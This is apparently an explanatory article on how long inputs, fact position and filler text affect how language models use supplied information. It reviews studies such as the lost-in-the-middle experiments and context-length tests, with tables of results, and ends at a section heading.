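# Cognitive overload in language models: how long inputs and long reasoning affect the use of supplied information

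## What does it mean to say that a language model is overloaded?

Cognitive overload in a language model is a decline in how well the model uses supplied information as the accompanying material increases in amount, density or difficulty. Supplied information means the facts, instructions or reasoning from an earlier stage of the work that the model is given to use. The term comes from educational psychology, where it describes a student who faces more new material than they can process at once. People who build and study language models borrowed it because these systems often have all the information they need and still answer as if some of it were missing.

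### What a model has in front of it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. It produces one token at a time, based on its context, which includes the user's question, any documents, the product developer's instructions, and the text the model has already written. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can accept at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels, for the current Claude models and 200,000 tokens for older ones. Overload concerns text that fits in the window; if the input alone exceeds it, the system returns an error message instead of an answer.

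The model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention, which Gong (2026) describes roughly as follows in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. At the current position in the text, the model scores every earlier position, converts the scores to weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. Many small units called attention heads do this in parallel and in successive layers, each with its own weights.

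Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer, and developers train reasoning models specifically to write long ones. These traces take up context, and Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while most of its older models dropped it. Agents add even more text to the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model runs a search or a piece of code, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Each result goes into the context, so late in a long task, most of what the model reads may be text it wrote or fetched itself.

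### The claim as an experiment

To test for overload, an experimenter asks a model a question with only the facts needed to answer it, then repeats the same question and facts with more or denser text around them. If the answers get worse, the surrounding text is responsible. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) applies this principle by pairing prompts that present the same problem in an easier and a harder way.

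The bare condition matters because a wrong answer can have simpler causes than overload. The model may never have had the fact. In the contract tests of *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a study from November 2026, a model got one question wrong without the contract's own definition of a term and right once it saw the definition. Or the model may be unable to apply the fact even when it is given nothing else. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often each happens by putting questions about Australian clinical rules to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, once without help and once with the governing clause attached. In 765 cases a model answered wrongly without the clause. Adding the clause corrected 684 of those answers, nearly nine in ten, but the other 81 stayed wrong even though the model had a short, exactly relevant text. In an experiment that tested only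 long documents, such failures would have looked like overload.

Average accuracy can understate the effect of added context. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding context changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so much of the effect cancels out in the average. The affected questions also differ from model to model. A fair test therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the added context, preferably over several attempts, since answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same.

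### Finding a fact and using it

Suppose a lease contains this clause: "The tenant may end the lease on sixty days' notice, except that during the first year the landlord's written consent is also required." A tenant in her eighth month asks a model what she needs to end the lease. The correct answer is sixty days' notice and the landlord's written consent.

A model can go wrong here in three ways. It can ignore the clause and answer from general knowledge that thirty days' notice is usual. It can reduce the clause to its main rule, dropping the exception, and answer that sixty days' notice is enough. Or it can misread the clause and answer that consent replaces notice in the first year. Deleting text helps to distinguish these errors. If the model ignored the clause, deleting all of it doesn't change the answer. If the model simplified the clause, deleting the whole clause changes the answer,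 but deleting only the exception doesn't. If the model misread the clause, deleting the exception does change the answer, because the model used the exception but misunderstood it.

Exceptions to rules cause models trouble, although how much depends on the scoring. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models written safety policies and asked which rules a conversation had broken. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% once the policies also contained exceptions and conditions. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports much lower error rates, with models failing to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoking an invalid one in 1.3%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because a SafePyramid policy has about twenty rules and misjudging one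 makes the whole set wrong. Twenty independent judgements, each correct 97% of the time, yield a perfect set only about 54% of the time. A small error rate per fact can therefore become a large error rate per document even without overload.

All three errors can occur even when the model has found the clause. Finding a fact means picking it out of the context, which is usually tested by asking the model to repeat it. Using the fact means applying it correctly in the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Asked for x3, a model answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces inserted before the question, it restated every condition correctly, wrote that x2 equals 100, and then concluded that it lacked the value of x2. The same gap appeared in a larger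 test, where Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word from inputs of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

In that experiment, however, the model recited and solved in separate runs, so the recitation proves that it could find the text but not that it did so while solving. Evidence from inside the models partly answers this question. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) showed that models encode where the needed information is but often fail to use it in the answer. Gong looked at single errors in the N-back task, a memory test in which the subject sees a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that carry out the task had usually still attended to the right letter; they attended elsewhere in at most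 16% of the misses. The 15 models were old or small by the standards of 2026, the largest having 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the proportions may differ in current models. But the result establishes that a model can find the right information and still fail to use it within a single answer.

### What cognitive load theory explains, and where it stops

The psychologist John Sweller gave the first full account of cognitive load theory in 1988, as a theory of how to teach. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes its current form. New information must pass through working memory, which can process only a few elements at a time and hold them only briefly. Long-term memory has no such limit, and knowledge organised there returns to working memory as a single element. A fluent reader takes in the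 word "characteristics" at a glance, whereas a beginner has to process a row of separate shapes. The load that a page places on working memory therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

The theory sorts load by its origin. Intrinsic load comes from the task and depends on how many elements a learner must consider together, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, as when a diagram is on one page and its labels are on another. In 1998 the same three psychologists counted the effort that goes into learning itself as a third kind, germane load, which took up whatever working memory a reduction in extraneous load had freed. Total load should then have stayed constant when teachers improved their materials, but studies repeatedly measured a fall. Sweller and colleagues now count only intrinsic and extraneous load as basic categories, and they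 use "germane" for the share of working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic demands of the task.

The distinction between task and presentation applies well to language models because an experimenter can vary either one without changing the other, and several recent benchmarks use this distinction. Germane load hardly applies, because it concerns lasting learning and answering a question does not ordinarily change a model's parameters.

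The idea of a small working memory that fills up is the part of the theory most likely to mislead when applied to language models. Sweller and colleagues describe a "transient information effect": listeners must hold speech in mind because it vanishes as it is spoken, whereas readers can look back at a printed page. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about memory tests, which force people to use working memory by showing them one item after another. A model is like a reader with the page open, because it can attend to its whole context at every token and nothing drops out before the window is full. Gong concludes that any limit must arise when the model retrieves an item and uses it to decide. Results on standard memory tests are consistent with this. People can hold about four chunks of information in working memory, but the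 nine models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) scored close to the maximum on the same tasks as people. To imitate human performance, the researchers had to attach an artificial store with room for four entries.

Engineers nonetheless describe models as having scarce memory. Anthropic calls the context window a "working memory", and its engineering post describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) bases a design for teams of models on the same comparison. The comparison is partly justified, since attention weights sum to one and a larger share for one passage leaves less for the rest. But a budget also implies that all work draws on a single pool, and there is little evidence for that. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models a second task while they counted items. One kind of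 second task reduced how high Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 0.67 of its usual level. In each model only one kind had such an added effect, and the result does not distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference.

Studies of interference also disagree about whether a single limit explains overload. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how far outdated values of an item disturb the recall of its latest value, and they argue for one unified limit. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also tested the reverse case, in which newer information disturbs the recall of older information. Resistance to one kind of interference correlated only weakly with resistance to the other (r = 0.21), which is hard to reconcile with a single limit. Both studies agree that the size of a model's context window, which sets how much text fits, is a poor guide to how well the model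 withstands interference.

### Six candidate causes

Adding text to a context usually changes several things at once. The context gets longer, the fact needed for the answer is farther from the question, and the new text may contain passages that resemble that fact. A poor result on a long document could therefore have at least six explanations, and telling them apart requires different experiments.

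Position is the simplest factor to isolate, because a fact can be moved without changing any of the words in the input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed the same kind of task at different points in inputs of 64,000 tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the tasks at the end of the input and 8% of those in the middle.

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment must use filler with as little content as possible and keep the fact in a favourable place. Du and colleagues used blank space. In a stricter version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, leaving only the distance between the fact and the question.

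Distractors are passages that a reader could mistake for the relevant one. Testing their effect means comparing confusable text with neutral text of the same length. Wang and Sun give the example of a patient's blood pressure, recorded as 120, then 128, then 125 at discharge. If the question asks for the latest reading, the first two are distractors. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated, even in a control experiment that kept input length constant.

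Density is the number of facts or instructions the model must take into account within a given length. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a test of 20 models from 2025 in which even the best followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions. But 500 instructions also make a longer text than 50, so this result alone cannot separate the effect of density from that of length. A cleaner test keeps the number of tokens fixed and gradually replaces filler with more facts that the answer requires.

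An experimenter can vary the number of dependent steps by changing the question and keeping the text the same. If a passage says that A turns into B, B into C and C into D, one question can require a single link and another all three. The three-link question will probably be harder even with almost no surrounding text, because the longer chain raises the intrinsic load. If the gap between the two questions widens as the surrounding material grows, that would suggest that the steps contribute to overload. The drop in SafePyramid once exceptions appear may be partly due to additional steps, though the exceptions also added rules to the policy.

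The last possible explanation is the model's own mistakes. An early error in a reasoning trace stays in the context, and later steps may build on it, so the result looks the same as if the model had lost track of the facts. Researchers can test for this by replacing the model's earlier output with a corrected version of similar length and checking whether later answers recover. In Gong's experiment, the prompt already showed the correct answer for every earlier letter. All 15 models still got worse as N grew, so accumulated errors cannot account for that decline.

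## Does it matter where in the input a fact stands?

Position mattered a great deal for some leading models of 2023. It still matters for some models of 2026, though usually much less on the kind of test that made the effect famous. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved a relevant passage from the top of an input to the middle without changing any of the passages, and one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. The effect is now usually called by the paper's title.

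### The 2023 experiments

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. For each question, they collected Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, only one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system chose as the best matches for the question among passages that lacked the answer. The model read 10, 20 or 30 passages and then the question. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens, which was nearly three quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's context window at the time and is 0.3% of a one-million-token window today.

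The researchers also asked each question under two other conditions. In one, the model received no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the other, it received only the relevant passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in these two conditions and, between them, the percentages for 20 passages with the relevant one in five different positions.

| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Relevant passage alone |
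|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was high when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input and low when it was in the middle. At the worst position, its accuracy was 53.8%, below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. The other three models did better with passages than without them at every position. The prompt may have contributed to GPT-3.5-Turbo's result because it limited the model to the search results provided. A model that followed this instruction could not fall back on its own knowledge if it missed the right passage.

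The size of the effect also varied widely between models from the start. LongChat-13B scored 16 points lower at its worst position than at its best, and its score hardly recovered when the fact was at the end of the input, so its curve is more of a slope than a U. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by only 4 to 5 points. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on only 500 of the questions because of the cost, scored higher than the other models but still showed the U. Among the Llama-2 models, the smallest did better only with facts at the end of the input, while the two larger ones did better with facts at either end.

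Liu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Search engines list the best results first, so a model might have learned to rely more on early passages. They shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, which made the U slightly shallower but did not remove it. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which are easy to rule out, raised accuracy, but a position effect remained. The effect did not come from training models to follow instructions, because MPT-30B also showed it before that training.

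Their other task used almost no natural language. The model was given a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them, which requires only an exact match. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect even with the longest list, 300 pairs in about 16,000 tokens. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position, but scored 100% when the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so if the question comes only at the end, the model can't use it while processing the list. Repeating the question made little difference to the passage task, where performance still depended on the passage's position.

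### How much of the effect remains

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on all the models, measured the effect as a fraction of the original, and fitted a trend line by release date. They count a finding as "expired" if the trend line shows a fifth or less of the original effect remaining at 30 September 2026. The difficulty of finding facts in the middle of long contexts was one of 22 findings that had expired. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

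"Expired" describes the trend across models, and Queen and Zou note that an effect can remain strong in some models after the claim has expired. The verdict also depends on the size of the original effect. If the reference is GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap of 22 points, a fifth of that is 4.4 points, so a new model could lose 4 points when the fact is in the middle of the input and still meet the standard. Claude-1.3, with a gap of 4.2 points, would have met it in 2023.

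Results for individual models support the same conclusion. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 20-passage test in four languages, with 500 questions in each. They placed the relevant passage in each of the same five positions and drew the other passages at random from the same dataset. The next table shows the percentage-point difference between each model's best and worst positions when it answered without a reasoning trace.

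| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the four largest models differ by less than 3 points from their best position to their worst. Even that may overstate the effect, because the best of five scores will exceed the worst by chance unless all five tie, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500. But Li and colleagues saw a U-shape in most of the models' curves, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce, so there is probably a small dip in the middle. The random distractors also made this test easier than the main 2023 version, so the two sets of gaps are not strictly comparable.

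Among the larger models, language affects sensitivity to position more than model size does. In Arabic, the scores of Qwen3-235B and both DeepSeek models vary by 5 to 6 points with the fact's position, about two to three times as much as in English, while GPT-5.2's vary by only 1.2. The much smaller Qwen3-8B varies less in Arabic than Qwen3-235B or either DeepSeek model. English test results are therefore weak evidence of how the same model will handle an Arabic document.

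The differences between languages are even larger in multiple-choice questions, where Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among the options A to D. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's varied by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages tested. However, the options are short and stand right next to the question, so a model that favours one letter can do badly on this test without having any trouble finding a fact in a long document.

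### Where the dip persists

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, found the U-shape in three current models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, which chooses from a list of possible answers instead of writing text. They tested the models on BABILong, a long-text benchmark, using questions for which a single sentence supports the answer and texts of 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. They divided each text into five equal parts and grouped the questions by the part that contained the sentence. With the three lengths pooled, every model scored lowest when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

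The dip in the middle is weaker evidence of a position effect than it first appears. Liu and colleagues moved the same passage through every position, so each question served as its own control. Duan and colleagues sorted existing questions by where the sentence already stood, so the middle group contains different examples from the end groups. If the middle examples were harder, all three models would do worse on them even if position had no effect. Duan and colleagues also pooled the lengths, so their result doesn't show whether the dip is already there at 4,000 tokens or appears only in longer texts.

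The result of a position test can depend on which questions it uses. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, repeated earlier tests of position and context size with contemporary models. They repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes from the available questions and found that small subsets could hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. They recommend adding questions until the trend stops changing from one draw to the next. Results on both sides of the disagreement can therefore be unreliable if they come from too few questions, whether the curve is flat or U-shaped.

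### What could explain the disagreement

The effect of position depends partly on the model. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, MiMo-v2-Flash failed almost completely when the fact was in the middle of the input. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, found no such weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even with inputs close to the model's limit. Some models favour the start of the input and others the end, according to the survey of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). The average effect over 20 models can therefore be close to zero even when a particular model has a serious weakness.

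But model choice cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was tested in both recent studies. Its accuracy varied by only 2.7 points when Li and colleagues moved an English passage, yet it followed a U-shaped curve on the BABILong questions. Some difference between the tests must explain this.

The tests may have allowed the model different amounts of reasoning. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without a reasoning trace, and found that accuracy varied less with the fact's position when the models reasoned. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38.4% of them and had overlooked the most relevant passage in 27.7%. They found no clear reason for the remaining third. Reasoning therefore seems to help partly because the model compares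 passages before it answers, which would help at any position.

However, reasoning does not always remove the dip. *DecisionPivot* (2026) reports that users cannot switch off reasoning in GLM-5.3. Even at its lowest setting, the model wrote an average of 121 hidden tokens per question on one set of items. So GLM-5.3 presumably did some reasoning on the BABILong questions, and its results still showed a U-shaped curve. A trace of 121 tokens may be too short to compare many passages, and a larger reasoning budget might flatten the curve. Testing this would require running the same questions at several reasoning settings, with the supporting sentence moved through every position.

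The form of the task is another possible explanation. The 20-passage test asks for a short written answer, whereas Duan and colleagues had models choose from a fixed set of answers. Choosing from fixed answers is unlikely to create a U by itself, because the effect first appeared in tests with written answers. The dip doesn't require a difficult question either, since each BABILong question in this test depended on one sentence. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found a dip on harder questions, which required two to four linked facts. Answers were best with the relevant passages at the end and worst with them in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the position effects in reasoning tasks are largely inherited from the earlier step of finding the fact, which would explain why easy and hard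 tasks behave alike.

The same study proposes that the share of the window that an input fills determines the shape of the curve. The dip was strongest in inputs that filled up to half of the window. In fuller inputs, the advantage of the start weakened, and accuracy depended mostly on how close the fact was to the end. This could explain why some studies with very long inputs find no dip in the middle. The proposal fits less well with the 2023 data, in which 20 passages filled about 72% of the window of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 18% in the version with the larger window, yet the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at any position. If DeepSeek's window is anywhere near a million tokens, the proposal can't explain the DeepSeek results either, because both tests would fill only a small part of the window.

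### Short passages in long texts

The remaining difference is the size of the relevant text. In a 20-passage test, the relevant passage is about 5% of the input. A 15-token sentence is less than 0.4% of a 4,000-token text and about 0.1% of a 16,000-token one. A passage also gives the model more to recognise, because it usually names the subject of the question several times, whereas a single sentence may share only one or two words with the question. A model that is slightly less sensitive to the middle of its input could find a passage there but miss a sentence.

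This is the most plausible explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two results, but neither study tested it by varying passage length. A short fact is not always hard to find. Each pair in the 2023 identifier task took up about 54 tokens of a 16,000-token list, or 0.3%, and Claude-1.3 found the right one almost every time. But an identifier is unmistakable, so exact matching may compensate for the lack of surrounding clues. A direct test would place the same supporting sentence at each position in a text of fixed length, once alone and once inside a paragraph on the same subject that adds nothing to the answer. A deeper dip in accuracy for the sentence alone would show that passage length matters.

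### Position in retrieved documents

Position effects matter in practice mainly in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds passages and adds them to the model's input. An obvious way to use the U-shape is to place the highest-ranked passages at the start or the end. Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages closer to the start and retrieving fewer passages overall. Going from 20 passages to 50 had improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3.

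Tests of position usually place one relevant passage among irrelevant ones in a controlled setting. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) also tested passages that search systems had retrieved, and found that more than 60% of queries returned at least one highly distracting passage among the top results. A position that helps the model use a relevant passage also makes it more likely to be misled by a distracting one. When the results contain both kinds, these effects largely cancel out, so the order of the passages makes little difference to average accuracy.

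The effect of position still depends on what the search returns. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models with three types of distractor and found that both the type and the number of passages changed the position effect, which was not confined to the middle. Gabín and colleagues found that the effects of order and context size depended strongly on retrieval quality and the choice of model, and that conclusions from idealised tests did not always carry over. Someone building a retrieval system would learn more by shuffling the passages it retrieves, over a large enough set of questions, than by assuming that the middle is always the weakest position.

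## Does extra length hurt when the model can still find every fact?

Extra length lowered accuracy in most of the models tested between 2024 and 2026, even where the models could still find the facts, but the loss varied widely. One small open model lost 85 percentage points on a simple adding task, while two larger models lost nothing on it. It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from length itself, because every method of lengthening an input also changes something else.

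Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, gave five models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. As padding lengthened the inputs from about 250 to 3,000 tokens, average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy fell even when the padding was just more copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with these copies than with irrelevant text. But when asked for reasoning steps, most models left out more of the relevant sentences as the input grew, so they may have been failing to find the facts.

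### Evidence, filler and question

Du and colleagues used the same problems to test separately whether models could find the facts and whether they could solve the problem. They put the evidence, which contained everything needed for the answer, in one piece at the start of the input, where models tend to find facts easily. Filler came next, followed by the question. This layout resembles a long chat in which the user asks about something from much earlier.

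The study used four tests. VarSum gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them. GSM8K has school maths problems, and here the evidence included worked steps. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

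The first filler was a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The table shows results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The first column of figures gives the percentage of correct answers without filler, and the others give changes in percentage points.

| Model and test | Correct, no filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Recitation at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
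| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | −59.0 | −60.0 | −85.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −5.4 | −9.0 | −12.3 | −10.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −21.4 | −20.0 | −24.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −20.1 | −40.9 | −47.6 | −10.8 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | −44.0 | −47.0 | −66.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −27.2 | −28.9 | −34.2 | −10.7 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −13.9 | −16.9 | −20.3 | −28.9 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −17.7 | −23.8 | −34.8 | +9.5 |

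Mistral's VarSum row is the clearest case. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, the model copied out 99% of the problems exactly but solved only 2%. Two other rows are much weaker evidence, because a failure to find the text could account for most of the lost accuracy. Mistral's recitation on MMLU fell further than its accuracy, and Llama's recitation on GSM8K fell almost as far as its accuracy. In six of the eight rows, at least half of the eventual loss had already appeared at 7,500 tokens, far below either model's context limit.

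### Blank space and masked text

Essays give a model something else to respond to, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. In their small example with x1, x2 and x3, the model wrote that it had no value for x2 three lines after writing that x2 equals 100. Both statements came after the blank space, so distance from the original problem can't explain that error.

The distance between the evidence and the question could still matter, so in another version the researchers put the blank space at the start and the evidence directly before the question. In the last version, they masked the filler from attention but still counted it in the position numbering, so the question came 30,000 positions after the evidence with nothing visible to the model in between. The next table shows the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens for each version.

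| Model and test | Blank space between evidence and question | Blank space before both | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
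| Mistral, HumanEval | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Every figure is negative, which is the main support for the paper's conclusion that length alone hurts performance. The distance between the evidence and the question accounts for much of the loss in some tests and hardly any in others. Moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's VarSum loss from 48 points to 20 but left its MMLU loss almost unchanged.

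Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. With no filler, Mistral scored 70.6, 70.0, 64.2 and 64.5 on GSM8K in the four experiments, so chance or details of the set-up can produce a gap of about 6 points on that test.

### The larger models of the time

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, by putting blank space between the evidence and the question. The table shows the change at 30,000 tokens.

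| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

The table omits a VarSum figure for Claude because the paper prints the same row of Claude numbers for VarSum and HumanEval. The numbers fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems, while every other VarSum score is a whole percentage.

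The abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models. Among the closed models, only Claude's MMLU result falls in that range, and it is suspect. Claude's accuracy fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing on questions with four options. Worse reasoning alone would not normally push accuracy below chance. Many of Claude's outputs probably did not name an option in the required form, perhaps because the model treated the blank space as a sign that something was missing.

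Apart from that result, the closed models lost at most 7 points at this length, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. These models were tested only with blank space as the added text, and they might have lost more with essays. The masking test covered only Llama and Mistral because it requires access to a model's internals. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results show how length could affect small models of that period but are weak evidence about a leading model of late 2026.

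### Is the filler neutral?

Experiments with blank or masked filler show a pure length effect only if the filler adds nothing but length. Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* with a simpler task, recalling a four-digit code from one sentence. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and it was either visible or masked. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled the code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when it was masked.

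Hiding irrelevant text from a model should not make a fact harder to recall. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. Some figures from Du and colleagues fit this explanation, since Llama lost 7 points on GSM8K with blank space and 19.6 with masked filler. When Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU with two other small models, accuracy again fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the result is reproducible, but it can't be used to measure how much length alone reduces accuracy.

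Blank space can also reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary visible filler, and 36.0% with about the same amount of blank space. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost all cases when runs of meaningless filler exceeded 1,024 tokens, and attributes this to the rarity of such runs in training text.

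That leaves the essays as the most natural filler in the original experiments, and the losses with them were large. But the essays may distract the model as well as lengthen the input, and Liu did not test ordinary visible filler on exam questions beyond about 4,000 tokens. Running the four tests at 30,000 tokens with several kinds of dull but normal prose would settle the question.

Other recent work suggests that length can hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly up to 28,000 tokens, while its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000. However, these were different tasks, with only 30 trials at each length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), accuracy on questions at the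 lowest level of proof depth fell from 99.1% in contexts of about 130 tokens to 85.5% in contexts of about 2,600. The longer contexts were used for problems of every depth, so the extra text was presumably logical material that could distract as well as add length.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on classifying and counting many short items. The number of items affected their success more than the length of the context did.

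### Chroma's tests of 18 models

The effect is best known as "context rot", a name from Chroma's technical report *Context Rot* (2025). The report tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which keeps inputs short, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that long inputs are unreliable. It published its code, which makes the tests easier to check.

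In one group of tests, Chroma hid the same sentence in longer and longer texts and asked the same question about it each time. Accuracy fell with length, and fell faster when the sentence and the question were less similar in meaning. All 18 models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, so the number of tokens was not the only thing that affected accuracy.

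Another test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores, but a gap remained. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, and it replied that the dates were not in the history, although they were.

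This comparison is closer to everyday use than a test padded with blank space, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The full history also contained passages that could mislead the model, and the model had to find the relevant parts before using them.

Chroma's simplest task required no search. A model had to copy a series of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, such as a single "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". All the models became less accurate as the series grew, and some began to write words that were not in the input. Since the answer had to be as long as the input, the errors could come from either reading or writing a long text.

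### Less reasoning on the same problem

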